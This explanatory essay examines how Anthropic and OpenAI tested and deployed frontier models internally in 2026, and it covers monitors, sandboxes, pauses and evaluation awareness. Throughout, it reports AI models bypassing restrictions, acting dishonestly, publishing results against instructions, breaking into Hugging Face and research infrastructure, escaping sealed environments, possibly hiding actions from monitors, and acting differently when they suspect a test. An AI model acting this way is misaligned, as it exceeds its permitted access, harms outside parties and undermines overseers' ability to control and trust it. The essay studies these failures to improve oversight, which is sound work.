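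By almost every measure, though, Mythos Preview was also the best-behaved model Anthropic had trained. The company compares it to an experienced mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but leads clients up more dangerous mountains. As an invented example, suppose a new model acts recklessly half as often per task as the old one, but staff give it four times as many unsupervised tasks and each mistake does twice the damage. The total harm would be 0.5 × 4 × 2 = 4 times as high, even though a test that measured only how often the model misbehaves per task would show an improvement.

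### Why the window missed it

Anthropic gives three reasons. The automated auditor has trouble faking very long working sessions, and the worst behaviour was so rare that finding it would have taken a large number of transcripts. Only a few people had access, so the model was used in a narrower range of situations. The team had only 24 hours, so it concentrated on the most blatant failures.

The company's later monitoring gives some idea of how rare the behaviour was. The company found attempts to bypass a restriction in fewer than 0.01% of completions, and clearly dishonest behaviour in fewer than 0.0002%. (A completion is one response from the model, and a long session may contain many.) By the 3/*n* rule, testers would need about 30,000 representative completions for a 95% chance of seeing at least one bypass attempt, and about 1.5 million for clearly dishonest behaviour. Both figures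 are minimums, because the measured rates are upper limits.

Suppose each person's work with the model produces 500 completions a day, which is an invented figure:

| Who has access for one day | Completions | Chance of at least one case at 0.01% | Chance of at least one case at 0.0002% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 testers | 10,000 | 63% | 2% |
| 2,000 staff | 1,000,000 | Nearly 100% | 86% |

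Rarity could easily explain why a small group missed the dishonest behaviour, since 20 testers would need 150 days to collect 1.5 million completions. It is a less convincing explanation for why they missed the attempts to bypass restrictions. Twenty people would probably see one of those in a day if their work resembled everyone else's, and automated tests can produce far more completions than 20 people can. The attempts were more likely missed because the tests didn't resemble real work. According to Anthropic, the attempts were most common when the model lacked the access it needed for a task, or when a bug or an outage stopped it from finishing. Testers who give a model well-prepared tasks on working machines rarely create either situation.

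If "a few dozen" significant incidents means 36, and they happened over the six weeks between 24 February and the system card's publication on 7 April, the company averaged a little under one a day. A full day of company-wide use would have had a 58% chance of producing at least one. A group that did 1% as much work would have had a chance below 1% in a day and about 6% in a week. The true rate in the first weeks was probably higher, because most of the incidents involved early versions. Even so, giving the same few testers more time would have helped much less than widening the range of work, unless they had used the extra time to build better tests.

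Replaying a week of the company's real prompts doesn't require giving anyone access to the new model, but it doesn't fully avoid this problem. The recorded results stop fitting as soon as the new model does something the old one didn't. Staff had also written those prompts for earlier, weaker models, so the recorded week couldn't include work that nobody had yet thought of giving to a model. Once staff had Mythos Preview, they gave it harder tasks and more access, and checked on it less often.

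Anthropic went from a small testing group to widespread use in a single step, but it could have added a stage in between. If 5% of staff had used the model for two weeks on work that was easy to undo, the same estimate gives a 45% chance that they would have encountered a significant incident, at a twentieth of the daily risk of giving everyone access. The company might then have known what to look for before the full release to staff.

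Anthropic judged the window worthwhile and decided to repeat it for future models. It planned to rehearse the tests on earlier versions first and to run more of them inside its real agent tools. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes a section on its "pre-internal-deployment review process", so the check seems to have become routine. The company was less confident overall by then. In February it had rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as very low, but Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 rates it as low, because of incidents during cybersecurity evaluations.

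### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI also found important problems only after its staff began using a new model. In May 2026 the company announced that an internal model, designed to work by itself for very long periods, had disproved a geometry conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that during limited, monitored use, this model behaved in ways the company's tests hadn't captured, and the company withdrew access.

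Earlier models usually gave up when they met an obstacle, but this one kept trying. Capable models sometimes got around their restrictions at both OpenAI and Anthropic, as Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) also reports.

In one of OpenAI's examples, a model received conflicting instructions while working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only in the company's Slack, but it published them on GitHub, following the contest's rules for entrants. OpenAI quickly closed the entry, but other contestants had already read it, and six later record-setting entries cited it. OpenAI couldn't undo the leak, though in this case it was harmless and even useful to other people.

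Before restoring access, OpenAI turned the failures it had seen into new tests. It also trained the model to remember instructions better, because it had found that its models got worse at this over long sessions. Gamage had found a similar decline in chat models. OpenAI also gave users a clearer view of what the model had done. The most important addition was probably a monitor that reads the whole sequence of the model's actions, because a harmful plan can consist of steps that each look acceptable. If the monitor detects signs that the model is crossing a boundary, it can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue.

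OpenAI tested this by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more than the old ones, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence. OpenAI had built the safeguards in response to the same kinds of failure, so the replay is little evidence of how well they would catch new kinds. OpenAI also notes that the model may not repeat its bad action in a replay.

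The company then restored limited access, and several weeks later it reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards. It didn't give the number of sessions, so this result is hard to interpret.

### Taking the tools away

OpenAI published that account on 20 July 2026. On the same day it shut down the container service that gave models an enclosed place to run programs during training. It had discovered that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. Earlier that month, during an internal test, OpenAI's models had also broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

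OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company stopped running its most advanced models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. In August, OpenAI added restrictions on Astra, an upcoming model that it thought might be capable of very serious cyberattacks. It limited the model's network and tool access and paused internal work with it that didn't meet the new security requirements.

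| What OpenAI withheld in 2026 | When | How it lifted the restriction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Internal access to the long-running model | Before 20 July | Limited access again, with the new monitor |
| Code execution and internet tools for advanced models in research clusters | From July | A safer way of executing code, then a separate check of each kind of work |
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Two weeks in the summer | After more security tests and wider monitoring |
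| Work with Astra that fell short of the new security requirements | From August | As each kind of work moved to a more secure environment |
| Training and evaluation of its most capable models, and other use of them with tools | From 20 September | Resumed on 1 October, with no internet access during training |

A model without tools can only produce text. It may be very good at finding weaknesses in software, but it can't run a program that exploits one. Withholding tools works even if the model has bad aims, the monitor misses something or a tired employee would have approved the action. It doesn't prevent harm done through text alone.

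The main drawback is that a great deal of research stops. A model learning to program by reinforcement needs its programs run, because the reward depends on whether they work. Withholding tools from an agent because it misuses them also prevents researchers from studying the misuse. OpenAI's restrictions interrupted safety research too, and the company moved that work to the new environments first. A significant number of Astra projects were still on hold on 18 August. OpenAI writes of "great cost and delays to frontier research", but stresses that the summer pause on reinforcement learning didn't halt all research.

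Executing code in a sealed environment is a compromise that lets the model write a program, run it, see the error and try again without affecting anything outside, as long as the seal holds. In September the seal failed when a research model briefly gained limited internet access, and OpenAI halted its most capable models again. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates this incident to 2 September, but OpenAI's report dates it to the 20th. The later date fits The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, which quotes the company's statement that it resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began.

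During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. After the Hugging Face incident, it had already closed many of the connections that a model could use to reach the internet, but it had kept some for logging, measuring performance and checking users' identities. These are examples of what Lampson called legitimate channels. The agents found weaknesses in "almost every one of these services", according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses and tightened its network rules. It now plans to train its most advanced models without internet access until it considers its safeguards adequate.

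Offline training probably also causes a problem later. A model that will eventually use the web for customers has to practise on copies and simulations, which are tidier than real websites. It first encounters real websites after training, when OpenAI has fewer chances to correct it. The company could address this by then adding another restricted phase, with a short list of permitted sites and a person approving anything the model sends.

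### Watching a model that still has its tools

Monitoring lets the work continue, but it uses computing power. OpenAI's system starts with lightweight detectors that read the model's activations at every token, much like the probes in Anthropic's classifiers. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more computation to examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and the sequence as a whole. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computation used to run the monitored models, though the figure varies a lot between kinds of work.

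Before the summer, OpenAI didn't monitor all training and use of models with tools. It now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, if the model is at least as capable as Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. Since 7 August, the requirement has covered every use of Astra with tools.

When the system detects something worrying, OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This sensibly puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue, but it isn't fast. If both steps take the full time, the agent keeps working for an hour, long enough to take 360 actions at a rate of one every ten seconds.

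An hour is much too long for a message to a stranger or an attack on another company, so those actions must be blocked beforehand. Monitoring and blocking can support each other. Through monitoring, Anthropic found very rare cases in which Mythos Preview put confidential information on web pages that outsiders could open, and the company then added automatic blocks against this.

A monitor's clean record is also reliable only if the monitor covers everything the agents do. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI told the two organisations that it had repaired every weakness affecting its production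 safeguards, but they hadn't verified the repairs. OpenAI's own tests in September were more reassuring, although its agents did get out. The company says it found no route to the internet that they could easily have used while hiding from the monitors.

### When the model suspects a test

A laboratory holds a model back to test it before release, but the tests are less informative if the model detects that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. A model that behaves well because it detects a test may behave differently in what appears to be real use.

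Anthropic examined Mythos Preview's internal activity as well as its written output to try to measure the model's awareness of being tested. It found signs that the model privately considered the possibility of a test in about 29% of transcripts from its main set of behavioural tests. The company thought this low enough that, together with its other evidence, it had a reasonably comprehensive picture of the model's behaviour. It had not applied the method to earlier models, so the figure does not show whether awareness had risen.

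Whether 29% is low depends on which transcripts the model suspects are tests. If its suspicion is unrelated to how dangerous the situation is, and it never misbehaves when it suspects a test, the measured rate of misbehaviour is 71% of the true rate. The true rate is then about 1.4 times the measured one (1/0.71). An error of that size would change few decisions.

But suspicion is probably not spread so evenly. Situations that offer a chance of serious misconduct tend to look staged, with a password left in the open or a convenient secret in an email. In another invented example, 50 of 1,000 transcripts contain such a chance, and the model suspects a test in 45 of them. The overall figure can still be 29%, but only 5 of the 50 transcripts show how the model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test, and the tests may record a tenth of the true rate of misconduct. The average for the whole set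 can be the same in both cases, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

A model may also consider that it is being tested without acting on that thought. Researchers can investigate this by suppressing the internal signs of suspicion and running the same tests again, as Anthropic did during the 24-hour window. If the model then behaves much worse, its good behaviour depended at least partly on recognising the test. If its behaviour doesn't change, that's reassuring, provided the suppression worked and didn't otherwise alter the model.

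Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, voiced suspicions more often than any other recent Claude model that they were being tested. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. Mythos 5.2 overstepped its limits 3.1% of the time across more than 1,800 test scenarios, most of which it could complete only by doing so, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5.

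Some of that large improvement could come from the newer model being better at spotting a trap, since a task that can't be done within the rules is a clue. However, Claude Opus 5.5 had almost the same rate, 3.3%, and voiced suspicion less often. A model can therefore have a low rate without being unusually suspicious, and at least part of the improvement is probably real.

Real inputs help because nobody designed them as tests. An employee's half-finished code, with its odd file names and misleading comments, gives the model few signs that a researcher is watching for a particular mistake. This is a good argument for silent phases, replays and limited internal use.

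A model that recognises its inputs as real work may still recognise that somebody is monitoring it. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* describes a warning in Anthropic's August report that models may understand their oversight better than researchers believe, which would weaken confidence that they can't exploit gaps in it. The report also discusses the possibility that a model might deliberately underperform to improve its chances of being deployed or to reduce the monitoring it faces. Chalmers had a similar worry that a boxed system might behave in whatever way would get the box opened.

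There's little sign that Mythos Preview did anything so strategic. Anthropic's monitoring of internal use found no sandbagging or long-term deception, and the model made no effort to be subtle in the attempts to bypass restrictions that Anthropic caught. But monitoring catches clumsy misbehaviour much more easily than careful misbehaviour, so this is stronger evidence against recklessness than against a hidden plan. Ordinary work also offers few chances to do something catastrophic, and even a million routine coding tasks may include none.

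### Is internal use a safe place to learn?

OpenAI concludes from its experience with the long-running model that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior." It therefore argues that a laboratory should test a model as well as it can, then let a few people use it under monitoring, and be ready to pause. Both companies' records support the claim about evaluations, since Anthropic's dozen tests and OpenAI's existing evaluations missed behaviour that appeared once staff did real work with the models. Anthropic also changed its training several times because of what it saw in internal use, and it believes this greatly improved the final Mythos Preview.

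The second half requires the use to be limited. OpenAI limited its use, at least with this model, but Anthropic moved to widespread use after a day. A model used only internally can also harm people outside the company. Hugging Face had no part in OpenAI's test, whereas the testers of Bing Chat had chosen to take part in theirs. Since July, OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

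Companies also have strong reasons to give staff a new model quickly. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of those models' system card by the blogger thezvi, cites METR's estimate that AI was speeding up research and development inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, possibly as much as 3. The estimate refers to an unreleased internal model. If 1.9 is right, researchers who went without AI for six weeks would lose nearly three weeks of progress at their usual pace. The research leaders who lifted the block on Mythos Preview would have borne that loss, so they weren't neutral judges of whether to wait.

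Critics object that outsiders have little say in these decisions. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, discusses Nathan Calvin's complaint that Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, one of its safety policies, contains no binding provisions on internal deployment. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied to Calvin's wider criticisms by listing sacrifices the company had made for safety, including delaying Mythos. His reply is a fair answer to the charge that Anthropic never gives anything up, but it doesn't address internal deployment, because Anthropic's own staff were using Mythos Preview widely while customers waited.

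Rules for public models may also not apply inside a company. The Next Web reports that the classifiers Anthropic uses to stop its models from helping with biological weapons were off in 133 million chats with contractors over the eleven months to April 2026, though they were on for the public. Researchers sometimes have good reason to use an unguarded model, but someone outside the team that wants the exception should know about it.

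Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* summarises an essay of 30 November in which Amodei proposed requiring companies to assess the risks of a new frontier model before training it or deploying it internally. Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test the model, and regulators could block its internal deployment as well as its commercial release. Independent evaluators would work inside the company with access similar to employees'. Anthropic had also postponed training its next model by at least six weeks to strengthen its safeguards. Amodei called this delay substantial because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart.

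Requiring a regulator's approval for every version of a model would slow laboratories in finding and repairing faults, because they produce many versions during training and each might wait several weeks. Regulators could instead approve levels of access. After the laboratory's own tests, 20 people might use a new version that cannot access the internet, but an outside review would be required before thousands of staff could run it with tools. The laboratory would keep most of the benefit of early use, and the reviewers would concentrate on the step with the most risk.

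Evaluators inside the company would be well placed to carry out such a review because they could see the monitoring logs and details of incidents, which a company can't always publish without exposing weaknesses in its own or other people's systems. METR and Redwood found flaws in OpenAI's systems even in a pilot, so outside review can find problems worth fixing. With continuing access, they could also have checked whether OpenAI's repairs worked.
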